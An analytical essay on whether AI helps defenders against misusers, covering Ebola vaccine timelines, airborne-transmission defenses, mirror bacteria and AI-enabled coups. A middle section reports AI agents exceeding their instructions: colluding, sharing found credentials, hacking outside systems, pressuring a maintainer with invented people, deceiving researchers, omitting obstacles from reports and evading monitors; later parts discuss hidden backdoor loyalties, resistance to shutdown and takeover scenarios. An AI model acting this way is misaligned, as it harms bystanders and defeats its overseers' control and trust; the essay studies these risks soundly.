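The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, promotes the 100 Days Mission, a goal of having safe, effective and accessible countermeasures within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. In *Bundibugyo and the 100 Days Mission*, CEPI's deputy head calls the Ebola outbreak a stress test of that goal.

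Vaccine design is already quick. According to CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026), Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in 36 hours, years before today's AI systems. US regulators first authorized the vaccine about 11 months later, so even instant design would have saved less than 1% of that time.

Early work on Bundibugyo also went quickly. Moran (2026), in *Work underway on vaccines, antivirals against rare Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak*, reported that animal studies of a newly designed vaccine had begun less than two weeks after officials declared the outbreak. The Serum Institute of India took two weeks to make trial doses once it had the materials.

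| Step for Bundibugyo vaccines | When it happened |
|---|---|
| Animal studies | Less than 2 weeks after the declaration |
| First volunteers receive a dose | Within 12–13 weeks |
| Trial of whether an older Ebola vaccine prevents the disease | October, after about 5 months |
| First Bundibugyo-specific vaccine joins that trial | November 30, after about 28 weeks |
| Expected results | Early 2027, after more than 7 months |

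On day 100, two vaccines specific to Bundibugyo ebolavirus were in small safety trials, and none was available to the public. By the end of November, the virus had infected more than 12,000 people and killed about 6,000, according to allAfrica's *First Vaccine Designed for Bundibugyo Ebolavirus Begins Efficacy Testing in DRC* (2026). Bundibugyo spreads mainly through contact with body fluids, so an airborne virus could have done far more damage in the same time.

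The delays had causes that a better AI model would not have removed. CEPI lists trouble moving samples, securing agreements across borders and finding laboratories to test vaccines in animals. Donors had also paid out only $333 million of the $518 million that WHO and Africa's disease control agency wanted for the response.

A trial also has to wait for people to encounter the virus. Suppose 1 in 1,000 unvaccinated volunteers catches a disease each month. In a trial with 30,000 volunteers, half of them unvaccinated, there would be only about 15 cases a month in the unvaccinated group. AI might choose better places to run the trial, but it can't make the volunteers there catch the disease sooner. The Bundibugyo trial improves its chances of recording cases by vaccinating the contacts of known patients, as allAfrica's *Two New Candidate Vaccines to Join Ebola Trial As Treatment Research Advances*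 explains.

Delivery may be even harder. The Associated Press's *First vaccine designed to protect against a rare virus that causes Ebola* (2026) describes violence against health workers and new cases among people nobody was monitoring. Most deaths occurred outside treatment centers, according to the Associated Press's *Testing of Ebola vaccine begins in Congo* (2026).

This outbreak is an imperfect guide to an engineered pandemic. A virus that threatened rich countries would attract more money and many more volunteers, and a trial produces results faster when the disease is common. But researchers had worked on Ebola's relatives for over a decade, which gave developers a head start they might not have with an unfamiliar agent.

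Preparation still saved time. CEPI found that developers started early trials of one type of vaccine in about half the time it took during the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic. They used "platforms", which are tested methods of making vaccines where only the part specific to the virus changes. Platforms can also save regulators time. Regulators took nine weeks to approve an updated Moderna vaccine for the Omicron variant of COVID-19. Governments could also offer a promising vaccine before the final trial ends, accepting a greater risk that it doesn't work or causes harm.

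### What AI has achieved in design

AI has made its clearest progress with antibodies, proteins that attach to a virus and can block it. A vaccine prompts the body to make its own antibodies, while an injected antibody can protect someone almost immediately. Developers have traditionally tested thousands or millions of candidates to find one that works.

Chai Discovery's *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025) reports that its AI designed up to 20 candidates for each of 52 targets, and 16% of the candidates worked in the laboratory. The company went from design to laboratory results in under two weeks. *Drug-like antibodies with low immunogenicity in human panels designed with Latent-X2* (2025) reports success against 9 of 18 targets after testing at most 24 designs of each type. One set of designs provoked little unwanted immune reaction in tests with samples from ten people.

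In these tests, a design succeeds if it attaches to its target, but a medicine also has to be stable, safe and possible to manufacture. Nabla Bio (2025) claims that more than half of the AI designs it examined met the industry's main standards for these properties. All three results come from the systems' developers, and a molecule that passes laboratory tests can still fail in patients.

*Broad Neutralizing Antibodies Against SARS-CoV-2*, a 2026 review, describes how Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory used computer design to repair an antibody that Omicron had made much less effective. The repair took three weeks and four small changes to the protein. The review also describes an AI model from Vanderbilt University that generated 20 new antibodies against the COVID-19 virus, 45% of which attached to it.

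AI can also search through antibodies that people's bodies have already made. In *Multimodal reasoning for broadly neutralizing antibody discovery* (2026), an AI system called ImmuneAgent found three antibodies that blocked three strains of H1N1 flu in the laboratory better than one established comparison antibody. It could do this even without anyone first sorting the immune cells by what they attach to, which might save a step in an emergency.

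Antibodies are difficult to supply to everyone. If a protective dose were 300 milligrams, a billion people would need 300 tonnes. Antibodies are more likely to be used to protect hospital staff and other essential workers until a vaccine arrives.

AI-designed vaccines are at an earlier stage. Researchers at the University of Cambridge and its spinout DIOSynVax used AI to design a vaccine component meant to protect against a family of coronaviruses, including ones that have not yet infected people. Technology Networks' *AI Vaccine Research Surges as the First AI-Designed Vaccine Enters Trials* reports that 39 volunteers received the vaccine and that it raised no safety concerns. Its effect on their immune systems was modest and varied from person to person. They had all previously received COVID-19 vaccines, which makes the result harder to interpret. BioSpace's *AI-Designed Universal Coronavirus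 Vaccine Clears First Human Trial* adds that the researchers are planning a larger trial and don't claim to have shown that the vaccine protects people.

A vaccine like this could be more valuable than a faster response, because people could receive it before an outbreak. But an attacker could still choose a virus from another family or alter the parts of the virus that the vaccine targets.

AI also quickly suggested drugs for the Bundibugyo outbreak. By May 26, SwRI (2026), a research institute in Texas, had used AI to pick nearly two dozen compounds worth testing. Yet the treatment trial that began in July used two existing treatments, an antibody and an antiviral drug. Finding candidates early is useful, but researchers must still test them before doctors know which ones help.

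### Can defenders cut transmission 18-fold?

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin is much more hopeful about measures that work without a vaccine. He estimates that better air quality could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and even a crude boost to the immune defenses of the nose and lungs by a factor of 1.5. Together these give a factor of 18 (4 × 3 × 1.5), and he gives a range of 10 to 20. He thinks this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles.

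An 18-fold cut in transmission would only just contain measles. Researchers often estimate that one person with measles infects 12–18 others where nobody is immune. An 18-fold cut would reduce that to between 0.7 and 1, but a tenfold cut would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8, so the outbreak would keep growing. A virus with an *R* of 3 would be much easier to stop.

The factors multiply only if each measure reduces the transmission that the others leave. Suppose 60% of infections happen in public buildings with clean air and 40% in homes without it. A fourfold cut in the public buildings reduces total transmission by a factor of only 1.8, and the combined reduction falls from a factor of 18 to about 8. The measures may also overlap. A person who isolates at home after a warning no longer benefits from clean air at the office, but may still infect their family.

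Adoption matters just as much. The table below assumes that each measure covers a given share of transmission, independently of the others.

| Share that each measure covers | Cut in transmission | *R* if it started at 3 | *R* if it started at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 times | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 11 times | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 7.3 times | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 2.9 times | 1.04 | 5.2 |

With 50% coverage, even the milder virus keeps spreading, though very slowly. The result is worse if the same half of transmission escapes all three measures, perhaps because it happens in countries that can't afford any of them. Together, the measures then reduce total transmission by a factor of only 1.9, and the outbreak can keep growing in those countries and spread back to the protected ones.

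Buterin's three measures are also at different stages. Filters and ventilation exist, but most buildings would need more of them. The threefold cut requires a device that detects an infection within hours without anyone asking for a test, and people would have to stay at home when it detects one. The immune boost is more speculative, and it would have to be extremely safe because millions of healthy people would receive it.

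His estimate is therefore a reasonable target for a society that has spent years installing these defenses, but it doesn't describe what would happen in a 2026 attack. Even so, defenders could miss that target by a wide margin and still stop a virus with an *R* of 3.

### Silent spread, several agents and attacks on crops

Masks help only once people know they need them. HIV usually causes no severe symptoms for eight to ten years, and it spread for decades before scientists discovered it in the 1980s. An airborne virus with a similar delay could infect most of the world before hospitals noticed anything unusual.

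Buterin thinks widespread real-time sequencing makes such an attack unlikely to go unnoticed. Sequencing can find a virus that isn't yet making anyone ill, but health officials then have to work out that it is dangerous and persuade people who feel well to take precautions. Clean air has the advantage of slowing the spread before anyone raises an alarm.

Releasing several agents at once would strain vaccine development more than the other pillars. If developers have an independent 70% chance of producing a good vaccine for each of five viruses within a year, their chance of producing all five is only about 17%. The programs would also compete for the same factories and trial staff. But a well-fitting respirator blocks all five viruses if they spread through the air, and the same sequencing system can screen for all of them.

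Crops need other defenses because respirators can't protect them. Sequencing can help farmers find a new plant disease early, and AI may help breeders find resistant varieties, but a new variety takes at least a growing season to produce food. Stored food and a wide range of crops would give people time to adapt. An attack on one crop would therefore be a slower and less certain way to kill people than a human pandemic, although it could cause famine in countries that depend on that crop.

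### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Natural organisms consistently use one form for their proteins and the other for the sugars in their DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each molecule. Nobody has made one, and doing so would be very difficult.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including Nobel laureates, warned against trying to create mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognize germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to recognize mirror bacteria. The predators that limit bacterial populations might also be unable to digest them. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Viral Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026) summarizes the warning and gives a timescale of 10–30 years for developing mirror bacteria. Amodei worries that an AI system far more capable than today's could shorten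 that timescale.

Mirror bacteria would be a much harder problem for the four pillars because they might infect people, animals and plants, and survive in soil and dust. When two people both wear respirators, germs passing between them must get through two filters, which gives a protection factor of 10,000. Bacteria from soil would have to get through only one, so the factor falls to 100. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors are less confident that 100 would be enough. Workers might need military-grade masks, and everyone would need buildings that keep contaminated air out. People could not stay inside forever because they would need food.

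Buterin acknowledges that his argument about disease doesn't cover mirror life, but replies that mirror life would not give the attacker a sudden, complete victory and that defenders could more easily see how to respond in kind. The first point is fair, since mirror bacteria would take time to spread across the world. The second is weaker, because releasing other mirror organisms would not clear the bacteria from the soil, and defenders would still have to protect people and crops.

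Prevention is more promising for mirror bacteria than for ordinary viruses, because an attacker can start from a natural virus but has no natural mirror bacterium to copy or steal. If scientists agree not to develop the necessary techniques, a misuser would have to invent them, which would probably require much better AI and a very capable laboratory.

### How much to expect from defense

Amodei supports many of the same measures as Buterin, including air purification, early detection and better masks, but he expects less from them because an agent can spread faster than defenders can organize a response. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Viral Weapons of Mass Destruction* also rejects the idea that AI will favor biological defense, arguing that finding one weakness in the human body is easier than developing, making and distributing a universal remedy.

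This objection is strong against new vaccines and drugs but much weaker against masks and filters, which work even if defenders don't know which weakness the attacker has found. Buterin's optimism relies mostly on defenses like these, and on AI making them quick and cheap to install. He and Amodei disagree more about how soon defenses will protect people than about which defenses are possible.

Until such defenses are widespread, Amodei's view is safer to plan around. A small group that released a virus with an *R* of 3 in 2026 could cause a global disaster even if every defender had better AI, because a vaccine would arrive too late and few buildings have the filters. For the next few years, protecting enough essential workers to keep society running through a pandemic is a more realistic hope than preventing one.

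Governments and companies have funded parts of a defense. CEPI committed more than $60 million to Bundibugyo vaccines within two weeks of the emergency declaration. *OpenAI-backed Red Queen Bio designs antibodies with AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has raised $36 million to design antibodies against bird flu and future viruses. Researchers are also running early trials of sequencing to detect diseases with long symptom-free periods.

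In July 2026, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded group of former senior US policymakers, added AI to its list of technology priorities. The Commission's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls for investment in AI that can spot unusual disease patterns in people, animals and plants, help develop countermeasures, and trace where an agent came from. It also recommends secure places to test AI models for biological dangers, and stronger DNA screening. The Commission has no power to fund these recommendations.

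In January 2026, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), which tracks the 100 Days Mission, found that the goal was still out of reach in many areas (*Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow*). IPPS's *100 Days Mission Scorecard 3.0* shows that research funding is falling for most diseases and most types of product, and that most candidates are stuck in the first phase of human trials. The closure of major US programs has caused further disruption. AI can supply more candidates, but they will face the same delays unless someone pays to test them.

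## Check that defenders have aligned systems and would use them

Besides enough money, defenders need AI that does what they ask, and they have to let it act before the attack is over. Both are assumptions in the case for the defenders, and events in 2026 gave reasons to doubt each.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking a hacking test, and the break-in didn't raise their scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work separately set up a message board, divided the work and shared login credentials they had found.

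The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. This is a bad sign for defense, because defenders need AI most for hard problems, and those were where the agents resorted to methods nobody had allowed. The agents also took on goals from one another. When one agent paused because it doubted the attack was authorized, another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. An attacker who could plant a message like that might be able to redirect a defender's agents.

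Anthropic had similar trouble. At the end of July, it disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations' systems during testing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing*. Muncaster's (2026) *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* reports that Anthropic found a fourth case in September.

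Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* describes another July test, which AISI and Anthropic reviewed in October. Mythos 5 was supposed to get protected information out of a simulated network. When that failed, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attack did not succeed. Anthropic then reran the test from one point in the transcript, and Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models. AISI found that Mythos 5 often acknowledged that it might harm a real person and carried on.

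OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September. The company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a report that the model had also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

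Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's report on the model, which found that it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. It also showed more signs of recognizing tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A good test score is therefore weaker evidence of how the model would behave in a real emergency.

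### How far defenders can rely on such systems

In these incidents, the agents mostly pursued tasks they had been given, but used means that nobody had permitted. No report describes a system that set out to help its developer's enemies. Unpermitted actions are still a serious problem for a defender. A terrorist may not care if his agent breaks into a bystander's network on the way to the target, but a hospital whose agent did the same could face a lawsuit and might have to switch the agent off.

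If an agent stays within its instructions on 99.9% of tasks and a security company gives it 100,000 tasks a day, the company can still expect about 100 violations a day.

The tests are not a fair sample of how the models behave in ordinary use. OpenAI and Anthropic had reduced or removed the usual safeguards in the two July tests described above, and OpenAI traced another incident to a contractor's misconfigured test, which mistakenly let models reach the internet. The accounts also don't give how many tasks went well, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from them. The gap between 83% and 0–13% shows that models differ greatly, so careful defenders can choose between them.

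However, some incidents happened outside safety tests. While working on a statistics project for Anthropic, Claude got around a paywall to reach vote totals that the state of Georgia sells, according to Business Today's *Anthropic’s Claude accessed Georgia vote data behind paywall*. It did not retrieve individual voting records. Antena 3's *Claude, modelul AI de la Anthropic, a accesat neautorizat datele alegătorilor* reports that one of Anthropic's models also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. These incidents did little damage, but they make it harder to blame every incident on missing safeguards.

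Today's AI systems are good enough to search software for flaws, because people can check the findings before acting on them. They are not yet reliable enough to pursue attackers across other people's networks unsupervised. So the second premise of the defenders' case, that their AI is aligned, holds for some defensive work but not for the kind that would need the most speed and freedom.

Doubts about alignment can also delay defenders. After the July break-in, OpenAI temporarily stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters on work that could execute code or reach the internet. It says that securing those clusters has brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It paused again after another model got out on September 20 and resumed on October 1, this time with no internet access during training. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access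 over security risks* reports that the company gave the current state of alignment research as one reason. Customers could still use the models already on sale, so these pauses did not leave them defenseless. But a developer that discovered such a fault during a crisis might have to withdraw the system its customers were relying on, while a misuser with an open-weight model could keep using it.

Defenders also have to keep outsiders away from the systems they trust. In late October 2026, the Turkish newspaper Sabah reported that an intruder had entered some of Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems through another company's software (*Yapay zeka devi Anthropic, başka bir yapay zeka tarafından hacklendi!*). Anthropic said the intruder did not reach its source code or its models' parameters. Someone who could secretly alter either might turn many defenders' AI against them at once.

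### Why good AI might lose to bad AI

Suppose that the alignment problem is solved and defenders have powerful AI that obeys them. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that they could still lose. He writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. His argument has five steps:

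1. Attack is easier than defense in many of the situations that matter, so good AGIs can lose even if they are as capable as the bad ones.
2. People do not fully trust even a good AGI, and responsible owners are reluctant to use one aggressively.
3. Good AGIs have limited resources for defense.
4. Because stopping a bad AGI is so hard, defenders would have to prevent people from creating one in the first place.
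5. Better cybersecurity, international coordination and a more resilient society are unlikely to be enough, which leaves only extreme measures.

He considers three measures: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, giving the job of defense to friendly AGIs that people cannot correct, and building an enormous defense system after a catastrophe. He doubts that anyone will carry them out. A safe system that is powerful enough would be difficult to build, responsible people would hesitate to use it, and a mistake could be disastrous.

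Byrnes writes about misaligned AGIs, so his argument needs some adjustment for human misusers. Whether the first step holds depends on the field, and the evidence for it is much stronger in biology than in computing. Limited resources matter less against a small group than against a superintelligence that can copy itself. But the second step still applies fully, because it is about the defenders. A government that is afraid to let its AI shut down a suspicious data center will be just as afraid whether a person or a rogue AI is running the center.

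### The first to go all out

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (Herd, 2024) gives the worst human a larger role. The researcher Seth Herd expects the first AGIs to follow their owners' orders. The owners could then use them to stop everyone else from building AGI, which he and others call a "pivotal act". Unless progress is extremely fast, this would mean sabotaging rival projects and then watching the whole world for new ones. The attempt might fail or start a nuclear war, and he thinks many leaders would not dare to try.

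More and more people would then have AGIs capable of improving themselves. Herd fears that sooner or later somebody would tell one to hide, build up its own factories and weapons, and take over. The others would hold back out of decency or caution, so the first person to stop holding back would probably win.

Herd's argument depends heavily on how many people have such systems. If each owner has a 0.1% chance per year of giving that order, the chance that at least one gives it within ten years is about 9% with nine owners and 63% with 100. He thinks the world might survive for a while with a handful of such systems under a few governments, much as it has with nine nuclear powers.

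In the comments, one reader pointed out a conflict between two of Herd's premises. If the first attacker can win and then stop all rivals, a pivotal act was possible, and a responsible government could have done it earlier. If stopping rivals is too hard, the attacker can't keep control either. Herd replied that such an act can be possible but so bloody and dangerous that decent people put it off, which leaves it to the worst person. This is a good reply on the question of domination. It also means the attacker's advantage comes from the defenders' reluctance, which could change once they saw what was happening.

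Another reader doubted that attackers have the advantage in most fields and named biotechnology as the field where they come closest to having it. Both sides can also grow their resources. Suppose a hidden attacker starts with a thousandth of the defenders' resources and doubles his own every month. He catches up in about ten months if the defenders' resources stay constant, and in about 20 if theirs double every two months. Defenders can therefore gain a lot of time without being as ruthless as the attacker, but they have to use that time to find him.

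Herd also considers having a coalition of AI systems watch everyone, with encryption to protect privacy, but he does not know whether that would work. He hopes that leaders will see the danger once they talk to a superhuman system and agree to stop its spread. His scenario is speculative, particularly the hidden factories, and he accepts that there are good arguments that it is not inevitable.

### What the law allows

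The law would require many defenders to hold back. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* considers what five kinds of bodies that might run a defensive AI could lawfully do.

| Who runs the AI | What it could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Protect its clients' systems | Few legal options on anyone else's servers |
| Police | Stop people who break the law | Needs a crime, and has power only in its own territory |
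| Army | Act abroad under the law of war | Usually cannot act against its own citizens, and may start a war |
| Security service | Operate in secret, at home or abroad | Discovery could lead to escalation |
| An AI that runs or closely advises a government | Anything the constitution allows | May need a democratic mandate of its own |

A lawful defender usually can't strike first at someone who has not yet broken a law. In one respect, a human misuser is harder to stop legally than an escaped AI, because the owner of an escaped system will probably want help stopping it and can give permission. A misuser whose system is doing what they want will refuse, and perhaps only the police could step in.

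Changing the law would give defenders more freedom, but the public might reasonably fear an AI with permission to break into any computer it finds suspicious. According to the post, the backlash against a powerful AI acting outside the law could be severe. Obeying the law also has advantages, because a lawful defender can raise money openly, work with the authorities and expect people to believe its warnings, while a terrorist has to stay hidden.

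These limits matter least against the terrorist group in the usual version of the claim. Many countries make it a crime to plan a terrorist attack or possess a biological weapon, so the police can act before an attack. International law also recognizes a state's right to defend itself against an armed attack, although lawyers disagree about how soon before an attack that right begins. Governments can also act against AI companies. In June 2026, the United States placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and Kumari reports that the company had to suspend access until the government lifted the controls later that month.

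The law helps much less against someone who gathers power legally and breaks the law only at the end. It also helps less when the attack comes from a country whose government protects the attacker, because the police cannot go there and sending an army could start a war.

### Deferring to people or keeping up

A defender with full legal authority still has to decide how much to leave to the AI. Wei Dai raised this problem in reply to Christiano's strategy-stealing argument. Christiano wanted AI systems to respect their users' wishes, including the wish to stay in control. Wei Dai objected that users make mistakes, and that a system that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that pursues its goals with all its ability. A rival could exploit mistakes such as a general refusing to approve a complicated strategy because he doesn't understand it.

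Christiano replied that the instructions could be broad. A user might ask the system to gain resources and keep them under the user's control, without choosing each step. Other AI systems could help the user judge plans too complicated to judge alone. He also wanted the system to follow what the user would want after careful thought. Wei Dai thought this created a new danger, because the system might ignore an actual order to shut down if it decided that its user would, on reflection, want it to keep running.

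The objection is weaker when the rival is a human misuser, because he also has to choose whether his AI defers to him. An AI that defers to a cult leader inherits his mistakes, and one that does not may stop obeying him. But a cult leader planning a single attack can tolerate more failures than a government, so he can delegate more to his AI.

If malicious software doubles the number of infected computers every ten minutes, and a manager takes an hour to approve a defensive AI's response, the number grows 64-fold in that hour. Letting the AI disconnect computers on its own would prevent most of that spread, but it might also disconnect the wrong ones. If it checks 100,000 events a day in a hospital and misjudges 0.1% of them, it will make 100 mistakes a day, some of which could cut off a patient's monitor.

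A sensible compromise is to decide in advance which actions the AI may take alone. Isolating an office computer is easy to undo, so the AI can do it immediately. Shutting down an intensive care unit's network or breaking into the suspected attacker's server is much harder to undo, so a person should approve it first. This removes much of the delay in responding to an ordinary cyberattack, but it helps little in a crisis where the only effective response is drastic.

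### Protection that needs no drastic act

The best answer to Byrnes and Herd is that much of defense doesn't require boldness. A hospital can install software patches and air filters, and a government can stockpile respirators, without knowing who the attacker is or using force. Defenders can do all of this lawfully and years in advance, so they can use AI they don't fully trust and have people check its work.

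For example, after its own incidents, OpenAI set teams of agents, running on its best hacking models, to look for weaknesses in its research systems. They found previously unknown flaws and ways to escape from virtual machines, which are supposed to keep a program separate from the computer it runs on. OpenAI fixed many of these problems. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that the tools had secured the company far beyond what its staff could have done unassisted. That is the company's judgment of its own work. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research also found several new vulnerabilities in its systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. Still, the same kind of model that caused the incidents in July was useful for defense by October, under supervision.

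Byrnes doubts that such measures would be enough. Herd, commenting on *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, thinks they would work against AGI but not for long against a superintelligence that can invent truly new strategies. He expects them to provide months or years of extra safety. That may be all defenders need against a terrorist group with last year's open-weight model, provided they keep adding new protection. His doubt is much more serious when the attacker is a state with its own superintelligence.

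Early preparation also depends on people acting before they feel threatened, which they often fail to do. For example, a better filter designed by AI won't protect a building if the owner won't pay for it. Buterin expects AI to speed up preparation, but he admits in *My response to AI 2027* that in 2025 people were "slow and lazy" and that much government work still ran on pen and paper.

### Signs that defenders are not acting

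This failure is easier to observe than most of the others because much of it is visible before an attack. Signs include computers that stay unpatched for months, a backlog of reported flaws like the one in open-source software, and programs that experts agree on but nobody funds, such as a stockpile of respirators for essential workers. In these cases, better AI would mostly identify more work that defenders then fail to do.

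Slow detection and approval are harder to see from outside, but OpenAI's timeline of the Hugging Face incident gives a rare example. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this discovery was. The agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers by July 11, and OpenAI's monitoring didn't raise the alert that exposed them until July 19. OpenAI had some of the world's best AI and strong reason to watch it closely, yet the warning took about seven weeks to have any effect.

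A hospital or a health ministry can test itself by simulating an attack and timing each step, from the first alert until someone with authority approves a response. If the attack would be over in an hour and approval takes a day, a smarter AI will not help until the approval rules change.

Outsiders may soon learn more about such delays. According to Antena 3, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force requires AI companies to report security incidents involving their systems, and the British government is considering a similar duty. The reports would be most useful if they included how long the company took to notice each incident and then to act on it.

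## Consider misusers who already control the leading systems

A duty to report incidents depends on a company's leaders wanting to stop them. If the head of an AI company ordered an attack, the staff who should report it would be working for the attacker, who would also control the company's best models. The usual claim about defenders also fails to cover a misuser who runs a state or company, because it treats states and companies as defenders.

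Suppose four companies each control 20% of the world's AI computing power and everyone else shares the rest. A terrorist group with 0.1% faces defenders with about 1,000 times as much. If the head of one company turns against everyone else, the defenders have only four times as much. If a government takes over three of the companies, it has 60%. Taylor's theorem, which requires the defenders to have at least half, then guarantees them nothing, and strategy-stealing works in the government's favor because it holds the majority.

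Insiders have other advantages too. A president or the head of an AI company doesn't have to steal or jailbreak anything. The president also commands the police and the army, who would normally stop a plot, and the company head can alter the models that hospitals, banks and ministries use to defend themselves.

### AI in place of people who might refuse

Even a dictator needs soldiers to obey him, officials to draw up lists of people to arrest, and engineers to shut down the phone network. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this dependence on other people, so that a very small group, or even one person, could seize power, including in an established democracy.

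The most direct method is for a political or military leader to replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. Suppose a coup needs the help of 30 commanders, and each independently has an 80% chance of cooperating. The chance that all 30 cooperate is about 0.1%. If AI replaces 27 of them, the leader needs only the other three, and the chance that all three cooperate is 51%.

This requires AI systems that can do the work, enough robots or armed drones to use force, and a chain of command in which nobody can overrule the leader. Fighting still takes large numbers of people, and technicians would have to maintain the robots. AI might replace office staff sooner than soldiers. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak worries that a government could send AI tax agents after its opponents. Unlike human officials, these agents would not leak the plan or resign in protest.

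Replacing an army with machines is hard to hide, because the government has to buy the machines and remove soldiers from their jobs. It is harder to see who controls the machines. Auditors would need to check who can change the systems' instructions, whether any other official can stop the systems, and whether the systems refuse illegal orders. A government can give a good reason for each purchase, such as saving soldiers' lives, so people may not notice the danger until it has replaced most of the army.

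### Hidden loyalties

The leaders of an AI project could instead train a model that seems to serve its customers but secretly serves the project's leaders. Davidson and his co-authors give the example of military robots that pass security tests, enter service and later carry out a coup.

The plotters would need control over the model's training, customers who give the model real power, and very few witnesses. They would not need political office or an army of their own. If the model then helped to train its successors, it could make them loyal to the plotters too, without further work by the plotters.

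Tests of the finished model may not reveal the loyalty. If it activates only when the model reads a particular ten-digit number, a million tests with different numbers would have a 0.01% chance of finding it. Evidence about how the company made the model would be more useful, such as complete records of the training data and of everyone who changed it. A colleague who saw something strange could also warn others.

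In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo observes that finding a hidden trigger like this is technically similar to finding a misaligned system that conceals its goals. Alignment research therefore helps find such triggers, but its weaknesses also apply. For example, a secretly loyal model that could recognize tests, as some models already seem to, could behave well during them.

Ngo would drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment and speak of a "misaligned coalition", a group of people and AI systems trying to seize power illegitimately, whether the people or the AIs are in charge. The term fits models with hidden loyalties, because outsiders might not be able to tell whether a treacherous model was obeying its maker or pursuing its own goals. But the distinction still matters for prevention, since better alignment methods won't stop a maker who wants the model to be treacherous.

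### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

Senior people in a company or government could also keep the strongest models for themselves. Davidson and his co-authors expect that these people would use the models to develop weapons, plan strategy, win over the public and break into computers, until they had enough power to stage a coup.

A misuser at a leading AI company might need only a small part of its computing power. Amodei expects that a developer of what he calls powerful AI could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. If a company ran one million copies at ten times human speed, 1% of them could do the work of 100,000 experts. The misuser's colleagues could easily mistake a project using so little of the company's computing power for ordinary research.

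Exclusive access is worth much less if rivals have similar models, so this method depends on a large lead and is most dangerous when that lead is runaway. The plotters also need to turn their plans into force, which means getting weapons built as well as designed. A company might gain that force by selling an army robots that are secretly loyal to the company.

The best evidence would be inside the company. Auditors could use logs to see who used the unrestricted models and how much computing power each project took. They could also compare the company's internal models with the ones it sells, which customers cannot do.

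A successful coup would give the plotters control of one country, but other states would still have their own armies and AI. The coup would lead to global domination only if that country already had a large enough lead over all the others, or if its new rulers could build one.

### Whom Amodei fears most

Amodei ranks four kinds of actor by how much he worries that they will use AI to seize or entrench power.

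| Actor, most worrying first | Why he worries | What limits the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party | China is second only to the United States in AI and already uses it for surveillance | China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity |
| Democracies with leading AI | They have good reasons to build AI weapons, which a few people could turn on the public | Safeguards against using the army at home, though some are eroding |
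| Other non-democratic countries with large data centers | Their governments could seize the data centers and run leading models there | Most cannot develop such models themselves |
| AI companies | They have data centers, expertise and, in some cases, daily contact with many millions of users | They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what they would need to do is illegal |

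Amodei runs a company that competes with Chinese developers, and he admits that discussing the danger from AI companies is awkward for him. His ranking is plausible for open repression, since governments already have police and prisons. It is less convincing for hidden loyalties, because the people who train the models are best placed to plant them.

Amodei argues that defenders could counter a dictator's tools with their own drones, better cyberdefense and ways of resisting propaganda only if they had comparably powerful AI, so the outcome depends on the balance of power in AI. He is probably right about drones and hacking, but some simpler protections don't need equal AI. Paper ballots, for example, are hard to hack however good the attacker's models are.

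A balance of power between states would not protect everyone either. Amodei fears a world split into blocs, where each government is safe from the others and uses AI to repress its own people, who have no powerful AI to resist with.

Amodei also doubts that nuclear weapons would deter a state with far better AI. Such a state might find and destroy missile submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches. Or it might take over a country through surveillance and propaganda, so gradually that a nuclear response never seemed justified. He doesn't claim that any of this is possible, but he thinks too much is at stake to assume it isn't.

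Slow political capture is a better reason to doubt nuclear deterrence than a first strike is, because it gives the victim nothing obvious to retaliate against. A state that destroyed 95 of an enemy's 100 missiles could still lose five cities to the rest. Nuclear weapons also don't protect citizens from their own government.

### Several developers and several suppliers

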